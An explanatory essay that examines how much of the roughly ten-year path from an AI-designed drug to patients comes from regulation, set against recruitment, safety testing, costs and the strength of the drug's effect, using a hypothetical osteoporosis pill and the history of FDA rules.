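# How heavy regulation could slow the arrival of AI-enabled technology

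## What stands between an AI discovery and a product in use?

Governments regulate most of the products and services that people's health, safety or livelihoods depend on. A company may not sell a new medicine until a public agency has accepted evidence about it, only a licensed person may prescribe it, and a court may later order the company to pay for harm the medicine caused. Lawmakers wrote these rules for inventions that arrived at the pace of human research. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing share of that research, and if it makes discovery much faster while the rules stay the same, a larger share of the time between an idea and its use will be spent testing it, getting permission and persuading people. Regulation accounts for only some of that time, though people often blame it for all of it. The rules discussed here govern products and work, not the training of AI models.

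Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that millions of copies of AI systems smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he still believed that AI could cure most major diseases in that time. A cure helps only once patients get it, so the forecast depends on trials, approvals and insurers as well as on laboratories.

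It is uncertain how fast research is moving in late 2026, and the best measurements cover research on AI, not on medicines. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude carries out. Claude "leads" 26 percent of that work, up from under 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It is less clear whether progress has sped up as much. In July, Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document that accompanies the model, that the model did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration. The September card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz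 (thezvi) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave a higher figure on 5 November after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. It found that the company's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, relays an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who attributes part of the jump to one unusually large training run and estimates a speed-up of about 1.4 times. She adds that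 the tests cover only work that is easy to grade. She also reports that Anthropic's latest stock-market filing says the company has now crossed its threshold, which is two years of progress in one. A doubling therefore looks plausible for AI research that is easy to grade.

### One pill, from computer to patient

Suppose an AI system designs a pill that makes old people's bones harder to break. Nobody needs a permit to design a molecule on a computer, so the obstacles at this stage are commercial. Managers may prefer another project, investors may decline to fund the pill, or a rival may hold the patent. Chemists then have to make the substance and test it in cells and animals. An animal care committee can reject the animal experiments, or the tests can show that the drug damages rats' livers.

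The first major legal requirement comes before the pill is given to any human volunteer. In the United States, the developer applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object and can halt the trial later if something goes wrong. An ethics board must also approve the trial. The pill then goes through three phases of clinical trials. Phase I mainly tests safety in a few people, Phase II tests for first signs of benefit, and Phase III consists of large trials to confirm the benefit. During these years, the project can stall or end because hospitals decline to take part, patients decline to enrol, or the company runs out of money or gives up after a weak early result. The time a trial takes also depends on its endpoint, the outcome it measures. Patients care about fractures, which take years to accumulate. Bone density changes sooner, and a trial can use it as a surrogate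 endpoint, a marker that stands in for fractures, but only if the FDA accepts it.

When the trials are over, the FDA decides whether the company may sell the pill. It can refuse, or it can ask for another trial, which for a small company may have the same effect as a refusal. Its decision applies only in the United States. The European Commission decides for the European Union, on the advice of the European Medicines Agency, and other countries have their own agencies.

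An approved drug reaches few people if insurers or public health services won't pay for it. American insurers choose whether to cover a drug and on what terms, and may require patients to try an older, cheaper one first. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence judges whether a drug's benefit is worth its price to the public health service. Payers may also want evidence that the FDA never required, such as a comparison with the best existing drug when the company tested its own only against a placebo.

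Once a drug is available, a doctor still has to prescribe it and the patient has to keep taking it. Amodei thinks medicine has an unusually good record at this stage, because people generally use drugs once they exist, even though developing them is cumbersome. Bone disease fits this view poorly. Many patients who have broken a hip never receive any of the existing drugs for preventing another fracture, although no regulator blocks those prescriptions.

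### The rules it meets, and some it does not

The pill's main legal obstacle is premarket approval, which bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. Other AI products face other kinds of law. Suppose the company also offers software that reads bone scans, makes the diagnosis and writes the prescription. The software may need approval as a medical device, but approval would not be enough, because occupational licensing allows only people with a state licence to do certain work. Each licensed profession has a scope of practice, the list of acts its members may lawfully perform, and prescribing is on the doctor's list. Better evidence about the software would not give it a licence, so either the law has to change or a doctor has to sign the prescription.

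An outright ban is cruder than licensing. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration prohibited civil supersonic flight over land, and an airline with a quieter aircraft then had no ordinary way to get permission, however good its measurements. Amodei names supersonic flight and nuclear power as technologies that work but whose impact has been much reduced by regulation or misplaced fear. The two cases differ in a way that matters for AI products, because a company that wants to build a reactor can apply for a licence and argue its case, at great length and expense, whereas a ban offers no such process.

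Liability applies after a product is sold. It imposes no waiting period, but a manufacturer or doctor who expects to lose in court will delay as if it did. Regulatory approval does not rule out liability. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court upheld a patient's award against a drug maker over a warning label that the FDA had approved. If a legislature abolished premarket approval, lawsuits would probably play a larger part in regulating products.

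Employment law has little effect on the pill, but it matters a good deal to a hospital that wants the scan-reading software to take over its technicians' tasks. It covers notice, consultation and dismissal, and in some countries the introduction of the software itself. In Germany, for example, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before bringing in technology that can monitor staff.

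### How a rule slows things down

The most familiar harm from heavy regulation is added latency, the time one product takes to get from discovery to use. Suppose a rule adds two years to that time for every drug. If AI multiplies the number of good drugs by ten, patients still get the full tenfold increase, but two years later. This harms patients, especially those who die during the two years, but it doesn't reduce the number of new drugs that reach patients each year after that. The delay grows when researchers need the result of one trial before they can design the next drug. Four such rounds would add eight years in total.

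A limit on throughput, the number of products that can pass through testing and approval in a year, makes waits grow for as long as discoveries outpace it. Suppose regulators, trial hospitals and willing patients can together handle 50 drugs a year, and AI starts to deliver 500. The queue grows by 450 a year. A drug that joins it at the end of the first year waits nine years, and one that joins a year later waits eighteen. Developers would put their best candidates first, so patients would lose less than the length of the queue suggests. The law accounts for only part of the limit. The number of people with a rare disease also limits how many trials can run, though regulators influence how many patients each trial must enrol.

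Amodei's optimism about medicine depends on this difference. He accepts that each drug will be delayed by about a year in total, but argues that medicine could still be transformed within 5 to 10 years if much of the work runs in parallel and each drug needs only a few tries. The arithmetic is right if as many trials as he expects can run at once. If there are too few reviewers or volunteers, some drugs will have to wait for their trials to start, so their total delay will be longer than a year.

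Rules also deter investment, so that nobody begins the product in the first place. An investor who wants a return of 10 percent a year, and who expects a drug to bring in $500 million after allowing for the chance of failure, values it today at

500 / 1.1⁵ ≈ $310 million

if the money arrives in five years, and at

500 / 1.1⁸ ≈ $233 million

if it arrives in eight. A project that costs $270 million goes ahead with the shorter wait and dies with the longer one. No one files an application for the dead project, so it leaves no mark in the statistics on approval times. Those statistics can therefore look quite healthy in a field that developers have abandoned. Bans and the fear of lawsuits do much of their work in this way, and so does plain uncertainty about what a regulator will want.

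### Delay compared with what?

Regulation accounts for only part of the time between a drug's first test in a volunteer and its sale in pharmacies. If the FDA closed, doctors would still want to know whether the bone pill prevents fractures, insurers would still hesitate to pay for millions of patients based on a computer's prediction, and courts would still ask what the manufacturer had known about side effects. Most of them would want some sort of trial.

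Regulatory delay is better defined by a comparison: the extra time before a product is in use, compared with the same product under the lightest rules that buyers, doctors and insurers would still accept. In symbols,

regulatory delay = T(actual rules) − T(lightest acceptable rules),

where T is the time from discovery to use. If the pill takes nine years from first volunteer to ordinary use, and payers and doctors would have insisted on six of those years anyway, regulation has cost three.

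Nobody observes the second term, so we can only look at cases where no approval is required. American makers of dietary supplements don't have to prove to the FDA that their products work before selling them, and many people buy them. Surgeons can adopt a new operation without any agency's approval if it involves no new device or drug; they rely on colleagues, journals and their hospital. Both cases suggest that private demand for evidence can be much weaker than the FDA's. But an insurer facing a very large bill has more reason to be strict than a shopper buying vitamins, so the supplement market is probably a poor guide to what would happen to the bone pill.

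Regulatory delay is also hard to estimate because the standards of doctors and insurers partly depend on the regulator's. Doctors learned to expect randomised trials partly because regulators required them, and insurers can rely on a review that the FDA has already done. Without the FDA, doctors and insurers might accept weaker evidence. Or they might have to hire their own reviewers, each with different demands, and take longer to accept a product, in which case its regulatory delay would be negative. Any estimate of regulatory delay therefore includes a guess about how people would behave without the regulator, so a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number.

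The definition affects how much of the wait for the COVID-19 vaccines counts as regulatory delay. Amodei points out that the mRNA vaccines were approved in nine months and says that about two would arguably have been enough. Regulation may not account for all of the seven months' difference, because part of that time was spent waiting for enough volunteers to catch the disease to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. Many doctors would have wanted that comparison even if no agency had required it.

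### Delays that would remain

For the time that regulation does not explain, Amodei's essay has a useful list. He borrows a way of thinking from economics: an air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots, and in the same way a world with abundant intelligence will find itself short of something else. Amodei names five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- the speed of the outside world
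- the need for data
- intrinsic complexity, which makes some systems unpredictable for any mind
- constraints from humans
- physical laws

Regulation is one of the constraints from humans, along with people's reluctance to change their habits and the behaviour of governments. The bone pill also faces most of the other kinds of constraint. Bone rebuilds itself slowly, and more computing can't shorten a year of follow-up. Animal data predict human fractures imperfectly. A factory takes time to build and equip, though part of that time is spent on permits, so the categories overlap.

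Amodei thinks that clinical trials involve unnecessary bureaucracy, but he attributes much of their slowness to the fact that most drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to tell a small benefit from none. In The Scientist's *The Translatability Gap*, Nathan Price of the Buck Institute, a centre for research on ageing, says that AI is rapidly improving the mining of scientific literature, while the capacity to run safety trials is not growing in the same way. His colleague Sherry Zhang complains that the field has no agreed definition of "healthspan", roughly the years a person lives in good health. Trials need such a definition to measure healthspan, and relaxing approval rules would not provide one.

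Organisations' own processes slow them down even without regulation. At Anthropic, for example, human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Engineers know this effect as Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process leaves the next slowest part limiting the whole. In a hospital, the bottleneck could be a purchasing committee that meets four times a year.

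Informed readers of the essay disagree about how long such limits last. Amodei expects them to constrain AI at first, but he expects AI to get around them increasingly over time, for example by improving the trial system, helping to create jurisdictions with less bureaucracy, or developing laboratory models good enough to replace some human testing. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives more weight to human imperfections and to existing institutions and laws. The disagreement is hard to settle in general because the answer depends on the obstacle. AI may well speed up the science behind better laboratory models, but a new jurisdiction needs a legislature to vote for it.

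## Why does a new medicine take about ten years, and how much of that is regulation?

The ten years that people usually quote for a new medicine run from the first dose in a volunteer to approval, so they leave out the chemistry and animal tests that come before. Estimates of the average differ by a year or more. *Global trends in R&D 2025* (2025), from IQVIA, a company that sells data and trial services to drug makers, gives 10.1 years for 2022 and 9.3 for 2024. IQVIA's 2026 report gives 8.9 years for 2024 and 10 for 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). A change of a year may therefore reflect a revision or the mix of drugs that finished that year. These averages cover only the drugs that succeeded.

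### From the laboratory to the regulator

ASPE, the policy office of the US health department, cites an average of 31 months for the non-clinical stage and 95 months for the clinical one. Regulation affects even the laboratory stage, because the FDA expects animal safety data and tightly controlled manufacturing before human trials begin. The agency's 30-day review adds little time, but preparing for it can be expensive, especially for small experimental trials. Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* describes early trials of engineered immune cells against cancer, in which researchers often had to use facilities built to mass-production standards, which can cost millions for a handful of patients. Australia allows more flexible manufacturing for small trials. Schiller told the US Senate's health committee that a growing share of industry trials is moving to countries with lighter rules for early studies,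 such as Australia and China. Companies may also move because trials are cheaper there, so the shift is weak evidence of how much time the American rules add.

The table below covers the later stages of a drug's development. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives the durations of the clinical stages and the review for 2011 to 2020. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the American industry's trade association, calculated the success rates for the same decade.

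| Stage | Average time | Share that goes on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and animal tests | 2.6 years | no reliable count |
| FDA check before human testing | 30 days | most |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% |
| FDA review | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the last four rates shows that about 8 percent of drugs that enter Phase I reach the market. Phase II has the lowest success rate because many drugs that seemed safe in Phase I turn out not to help patients.

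Costs rise as the trials grow. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen estimated in 2016 that companies spend an average of $25 million on a drug that enters Phase I, another $59 million if it enters Phase II and another $255 million if it enters Phase III. Their estimate per approved drug, including the cost of failures, was $2.6 billion, of which about $1.4 billion is money spent. The rest is the return that investors could have earned elsewhere during the wait, so a shorter wait would lower the estimate even if every trial cost the same. DiMasi and his colleagues used confidential company data that outsiders can't check. In 2020, Wouters, McKee and Luyten used public filings to estimate a median of about $1 billion and a mean of $1.3 billion, also counting failures.

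The FDA's own review takes up a small part of the decade. *Availability of Investigational Medicines* examined drugs that some patients without a good alternative could obtain before approval. The median review for these drugs took six to eight months, compared with 67 to 84 months for the research before it. Urgently needed drugs get quicker reviews than most, so the table's average of 1.3 years is probably closer to the ordinary case. If the FDA had approved every application on the day it arrived, the total time for the clinical stages and review would have fallen from 10.5 years to 9.2.

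### What fills the time inside a trial

Much of a Phase III trial of the bone pill would be spent waiting for bones to break. The FREEDOM trial of the osteoporosis drug denosumab followed 7,868 women for three years. About 7 percent of the women on placebo had a new spine fracture, against 2 percent of those on the drug. A difference that large might have shown up sooner, but hip fractures, which are more dangerous, are also rarer. Only about 1 percent of the placebo group had one, so the trial needed thousands of women and three years, and no change to the paperwork would have shortened the wait for fractures.

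Recruitment is slow for other reasons. Patients may live far from a hospital that takes part, have another illness that rules them out, or not want to risk getting a placebo. IQVIA found that filling a trial took 15.9 months in 2024, and considers faster recruitment the largest opportunity to shorten trials. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* found that only 74 percent of cancer trials reach completion. Regulators influence recruitment mainly through the number of patients they want and the conditions patients must meet to take part, though companies often add conditions of their own.

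Before a hospital can enrol anyone in a trial, its lawyers must agree a contract and a budget with the company, and an ethics board must approve the trial. This commonly takes months per hospital. In March 2020, the British RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments enrolled its first patient nine days after its organisers drafted the protocol, and by June it had shown that the steroid dexamethasone saves lives. British law still required ethical and regulatory approval, but the reviewers dealt with the application at once. Much of the usual wait therefore seems to come from queues rather than from the checks themselves. RECOVERY was also faster partly because it tested existing drugs in public hospitals and had few commercial contracts to negotiate.

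Paperwork mostly runs alongside the trial. Staff copy hospital records into the company's database, and monitors then compare the two. While patients are still in the trial, this work adds more cost than time. Once the last patient has finished, it adds delay, because everyone has to wait for clean data. Regulators require accurate records, but companies that fear an inspection may check far more than they have to.

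IQVIA's 9.3 years, or 112 months, might break down roughly as follows. The review takes 16 months and the gaps between trials take 17. If the drug goes through three trials in a row and each needs 16 months to recruit its patients, recruitment takes 48. That leaves 31 months for setting up the trials, following the last patients and analysing the results. This split is only a guide, because the figures come from different samples, companies often run trials side by side, and the first patients are already under observation while others are still joining. But it suggests that finding patients takes longer than any other single task.

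### Is 45 percent of the time really paperwork?

Marty Makary, then commissioner of the FDA, gave a much more dramatic figure on 28 April 2026. He told reporters that 45 percent of the time between a Phase I trial and the application for approval is "dead time" spent on administrative tasks, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026). He was launching a scheme in which companies send trial results to the agency as they come in. Healthcare Brew quotes him as saying that during the dead time "there is no ongoing clinical trial". Xtalks' *FDA Launches Real-Time Clinical Trials Pilot to Cut Drug Development Timelines* (2026) reports that he also said the share had grown from 25 to 35 to 45 percent.

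The figure has no clear source. Neither the FDA's press release, which mentions a "hiatus" between phases, nor its official notice, *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), gives a percentage. Makary may have been thinking of a study that pharmaphorum's *Leveraging AI agents to eliminate 'white space' in clinical trials* cites without naming. That study put "white space", roughly the time between the end of one trial and the next phase or submission, at 45 percent of development time.

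The share is much smaller in IQVIA's data, where the gaps total 17 months, or about 18 percent of the 96 months before the review. If the company also needed a full year after its last trial to write the application, the share would be 30 percent. The gaps were longer in 2022, at 32 months, and the IQVIA Institute found in its 2026 report that they had grown again by three months.

The European Medicines Agency has published documents that allow a more direct check, because they give the dates when patients entered and left each study. For 15 drugs, the dates are complete enough to reconstruct the whole programme. Patients were taking part in at least one study for 52 to 97 percent of the time up to submission, and the share was above 80 percent for ten of the drugs. By Makary's definition, then, dead time made up less than a fifth of most of these programmes. The sample is small, and all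 the drugs are from before 2018.

The best support for Makary comes from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a university research group that studied drugs American regulators approved between 2008 and 2018 outside the expedited programmes. Applied Clinical Trials' *Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed* (2021) reports that 82 percent of these drugs had a gap between Phase II and Phase III, averaging 17 months. The average rose from 12 months in the first half of the period to 21.6 in the second, so Makary is probably right that the gaps had grown. A drug that waited 21.6 months before Phase II and again before Phase III would lose 43 of 96 months, or 45 percent. The 45 percent figure may well describe slow programmes, but there is little evidence that it describes the average one.

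Rules cause only some of this waiting. Executives interviewed by the Tufts group blamed slow exchanges with regulators, but also late or incomplete information, disagreement inside the company and poor planning. Several thought companies ask regulators for more advice than they need. One mentioned manufacturing. A company should run its large trials with the form of the drug it will sell, and learning to make that form in quantity can take months or even years. One company estimated that talking with regulators and then rewriting the trial plan took four to five months, about a quarter of the average gap.

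If that company is typical, the review and these discussions together account for about 1.7 years of the decade. That time is easy to measure, but it is much harder to say how many of the remaining years companies would have spent on trials even if regulators had not required them.

### The 1962 law and the drug lag

Most of the decade goes on trials of effectiveness, not safety, according to Tomas Philipson, an economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers (Macias, 2026, *FDA delays cost Americans trillions and slow lifesaving drugs, new report says*). American companies have had to run those trials since 1962. Before then, a company had to show the FDA only that its drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. Then thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, were born with severe defects after their mothers had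 taken the sedative thalidomide. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required controlled trials to prove that a drug works, ended automatic approval and gave the FDA control over testing in humans.

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of the law in 1973. He used data from before 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs each year depended on the size of the market. If that pattern had continued, about 40 new drugs a year would have appeared after 1962, but only about 16 did. Peltzman also judged from sales and experts' ratings that few of the older drugs had been useless, so he concluded that the law had kept out few bad drugs. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their spending on drugs.

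Critics found several weaknesses in Peltzman's analysis. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law. In 1975, McGuire, Nelson and Spavins disputed how Peltzman had valued the missing drugs. The FDA's review of drugs from before 1962 also undermines his claim that the market had weeded out the bad ones. By 1984 the agency had assessed 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, nearly a third, ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for decades. Peltzman could reply that a count of products gives an obscure tonic the same weight as a best-selling antibiotic, but that reply is less convincing when the ineffective share is so large.

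A comparison with Britain partly addresses the problem of timing. In the 1960s Britain did not legally require proof of effectiveness, and relied on a voluntary committee that looked at safety. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain over the 1960s, so something other than the American law was making drugs harder to find in both countries. They attributed the extra American decline largely to regulation, which they estimated had multiplied the cost of a new drug by about 2.3 by 1970. This estimate seems better than Peltzman's, although it rests on only two countries. It concerns cost and the number of drugs, and we can infer little from it about how many months a lighter law would remove from each programme.

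William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, measured the delay to patients more directly. He compared the drugs that reached the American and British markets between 1962 and 1971. Nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States, and drugs that reached both countries usually reached Britain first. The American delay became known as the drug lag. Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year.

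The history of practolol, a beta blocker, supports both sides. The drug damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Regulators' caution spared American patients that harm, but it also kept other beta blockers that prevent deaths after a heart attack from them for years. The FDA did not approve one for that purpose until 1981.

The lag later reversed. Downing and colleagues found in 2012 that 64 percent of new drugs approved in both the United States and Europe during the previous decade had reached Americans first. A lag between two countries shows only how much slower one system is than the other, and it depends partly on where a company chooses to apply. But the same drug works on the same biology in both places, so at least some of Wardell's lag must have been avoidable.

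### Faster reviews

Congress removed part of the wait for approval with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies agreed to pay fees, which the FDA used to hire reviewers, and the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions. The law still required the same evidence for a drug. The US General Accounting Office found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. More than a year of the earlier wait had therefore come from a shortage of staff and the lack of a deadline.

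It is less clear whether speed made the reviews worse. In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. That same year, Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew had taken at most 56,000. By those estimates, the law did more good than harm. A similar speedup would be hard to repeat, because a review that now takes about a year can't get another 13 months shorter.

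### The COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines show how short the rest of the process can be. BioNTech and Pfizer gave their vaccine to the first volunteers on 23 April 2020. They chose the final version in late July and within days began a large trial that combined Phases II and III. By mid-November, 170 of the more than 43,000 participants had fallen ill with COVID-19, 162 on placebo and 8 on the vaccine. The companies applied on 20 November and the FDA authorised emergency use on 11 December, less than eight months after the first injection. Moderna's vaccine took about nine months.

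Very little of that time was regulatory delay in the ordinary sense. The FDA wanted a median of two months of safety data after the second dose, and the companies had this when they applied, eleven days after announcing their first results. The review took three weeks. The agency could have met the two months that Amodei considers enough only by authorising the vaccine on early safety data and antibody levels, before anyone knew whether it prevented the disease.

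Several of the conditions were unusual. The virus was spreading fast enough for cases to accumulate in weeks, tens of thousands of healthy people were eager to volunteer, and the vaccine worked extremely well. Development times for treatments for people already ill were more mixed during the same emergency. *Accelerated therapeutic development during COVID-19* found that their clinical studies lasted from 0 to 909 days before the company applied, and that the agency's review took 15 to 271 days.

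Other drugs could copy the removal of the gap between phases more easily than the other features, since it depends on neither the virus nor the vaccine. But it would be expensive. Only 29 percent of drugs that enter Phase II go on to Phase III, so a company that started both together would often pay for a large trial of a drug it would otherwise have dropped. A Phase III trial costs $255 million on average, so if the company completed every trial, it would waste an average of about $180 million for each drug that entered Phase II. Governments took on much of this risk for the vaccines by ordering doses before anyone knew whether they worked. Most companies prefer to wait for the Phase II results, and would do so under any law.

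### Eroom's law

Jack Scannell and colleagues observed in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over sixty years, the cost of a new drug rose about 80-fold. They called the trend Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of Moore's law, the rule that computer chips get cheaper at a steady rate. Scannell, with Ringel and others, reported in 2020 that the decline had stopped around 2010, although Teslo writes that the trend has held since the 1950s.

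Regulation is one of four causes that Scannell and his colleagues proposed. Each time a drug turns out to be dangerous, regulators ask for more evidence about the next one, and they rarely drop a requirement later. The second cause is competition from older drugs, which stay on the market and become cheap. The third is that companies tended to respond to failure by spending more. The fourth is that they relied heavily on screening huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target, which may be a poor predictor of what happens in a patient.

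The British comparison gives a rough estimate of regulation's share of the 80-fold increase in costs. If the 1962 law and its enforcement multiplied costs by 2.3, they account for 1.2 of the increase's 6.3 doublings, or about a fifth. Requirements have grown since 1970, so the true share could be considerably higher. But costs were rising just as steadily in the 1950s, before companies had to prove that their drugs worked, and they kept rising in the 1990s while reviews became faster. The trend barely responded to these large changes in the law, so it probably has other main causes.

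The bone pill shows why the causes are hard to separate. Cheap older osteoporosis drugs such as alendronate already prevent many fractures. A new pill has to do better, and detecting a small improvement takes a larger trial. Even if the FDA accepted a comparison against placebo, an insurer that can buy alendronate for a few dollars a month would have good reason to insist on the larger trial comparing the two drugs.

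## Would better AI-designed drugs make clinical trials shorter?

Amodei thinks better drugs would shorten trials, because he attributes much of their slowness to weak drugs. He writes that the average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects that a trial must measure carefully. He expects a drug that clearly works to get through trials much faster, as the COVID-19 vaccines did.

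Amodei returned to the subject in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel, not Amodei, said "suppose it takes a year for the clinical trials to work out". Amodei said only that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". One year is close to his view, though, because his 2024 essay gave that as the total delay for a drug. His forecast depends on better rules as well as better drugs, since he also told Patel that he worried about new drugs jamming the approval process, and that regulators might not need all the requirements they designed for drugs that barely work.

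In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo attributes the one-year figure to Amodei and argues that he has confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. AI may well lower the share of drugs that fail, but recruiting 1,000 patients at ten hospitals takes just as long however confident the company is in its drug.

Her distinction is sound, but it is a better reply to Patel than to Amodei. Patel's remark that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work is about the chance of success, while Amodei's essay is about the size of the effect, meaning how much better patients do with the drug than without it. A company can be almost certain that a drug works a little and still need thousands of patients to prove it. The size of the effect does change the length of a trial, and a standard formula roughly estimates by how much.

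### What a stronger drug saves

Suppose half the patients in a trial get the drug, half get a placebo, and researchers compare the average result in the two groups. The number of patients they need in each group is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely results vary from patient to patient. The other two numbers express how sure the researchers want to be. If they accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where none exists, z₁ is 1.96. If they want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one, z₂ is 0.84. For a weak drug and a strong one, the formula gives

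2 × 2.8² / 0.2² = 392 patients per group

2 × 2.8² / 0.8² ≈ 25 patients per group

So a drug with four times the effect needs a sixteenth of the patients, but the saving in time is smaller. If the company recruits 50 patients a month and follows each of them for a year, the trial takes about 28 months for the weak drug and 13 for the strong one. Recruitment falls from about 16 months to one, but the last patient still needs a year of follow-up.

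The leukaemia drug imatinib is about the best real example supporting Amodei's argument. In an early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took an adequate dose. Doctors treated the first patient in June 1998, and the FDA approved the drug in May 2001, before the large trial comparing it with older treatment had finished. Those three years are far less than the usual decade but about three times Amodei's figure.

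A higher chance of success can also save time, which Teslo's distinction tends to hide. Companies usually wait for Phase II results before they pay for Phase III. If 80 percent of drugs passed Phase II, starting both phases together would waste an average of about $50 million per drug instead of $180 million. Many companies might then choose not to wait, avoiding some of the gaps between phases.

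Teslo doubts that AI will reach such success rates soon. Most of the models are trained on data from cells and animals, which predict human responses imperfectly. To do much better, they would need detailed human data, which comes largely from small early trials that study how a drug and a disease behave in the body. Researchers would therefore have to run more trials before AI could design much better drugs. This seems right for diseases that scientists understand poorly, but less so where they already know which protein to block and only lack a good molecule.

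### Harms that a small trial would miss

A large benefit doesn't make side effects easier to find. If a drug seriously harms 1 patient in 1,000, the chance that none of 3,000 patients is harmed is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A company that treats 3,000 people without seeing a particular harm can therefore be 95 percent confident that the harm is rarer than 1 in 1,000. With 25 people on the drug, the company could rule out only harms that affect more than about one patient in nine.

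Even 3,000 people are enough only if the harm is so unusual that doctors would blame the drug at once. Heart attacks are different because old people have them anyway. If a drug raised the risk of a heart attack during the trial from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

Some harms also take time to appear. Guideline E1, issued in 1994 by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), addresses this for drugs taken long-term for conditions that aren't life-threatening. Regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan and elsewhere agree on common standards through the ICH. The guideline normally calls for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. It calls for more when the benefit is small, or when its size is uncertain because the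 trial measured a surrogate endpoint.

Human testing of the bone pill would therefore take at least a year, however good the molecule was, and the company would need more time to recruit patients and get through the review. Little of that year looks like regulatory delay, because women might take the pill for decades and most doctors would want to see at least a year of results first. The guideline's numbers aren't especially cautious either. Testing a drug on 1,500 people can rule out only harms that affect more than 1 in 500, and regulators already accept that doctors will discover rarer ones after approval.

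### Osteoporosis

Teslo's best evidence comes from osteoporosis, the disease the bone pill treats. Rats lose bone after researchers remove their ovaries, much as women do after menopause, and a drug that protects the rats usually protects women. Partly for this reason, 83.7 percent of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8 percent across all diseases. Osteoporosis researchers have therefore long had a good way to predict which drugs will work before the expensive trials begin, which is what AI is expected to provide for other diseases. Yet Teslo reports that those trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

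The trials are so large because fractures are rare. When researchers count events such as fractures, the strength of the evidence depends mainly on the number of events, not on the number of patients. With two equal groups, the number of fractures a trial needs is roughly

E = 4(z₁ + z₂)² / (ln r)²

where r is the fracture rate on the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group, and ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to hip fractures, assuming that 1 percent of untreated women break a hip within three years, about the rate in the FREEDOM trial's placebo group.

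| New pill | Compared with | Hip fractures needed | Women needed for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents 40% of hip fractures | Placebo | 120 | 15,000 |
| Prevents 80% | Placebo | 12 | 2,000 |
| Prevents 80% | A drug that prevents 40% | 26 | 6,500 |

Denosumab prevented about 40 percent of hip fractures, so the top row describes a good existing drug. The 15,000 women in that row fall within Teslo's range. FREEDOM needed only about half as many because its main outcome was spine fractures.

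The other rows support Amodei up to a point. A trial of a pill twice as effective would need far fewer women, or the company could shorten the trial by following 6,000 women for one year rather than 2,000 for three. But in a trial of 2,000, only 1,000 women would take the pill, too few to rule out a harm that affects 1 in 1,000, so the trial's size would then depend on the need to test safety. Doctors may also refuse to give a placebo to women at high risk when good drugs exist, which would bring the number back up to 6,500.

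Osteoporosis therefore shows that a high success rate doesn't shorten trials by itself. It can't show what a spectacular drug would do, because the field hasn't had one. Teslo blames the cost of trials for the shortage of new osteoporosis drugs in development, but cheap older drugs such as alendronate must also discourage investors.

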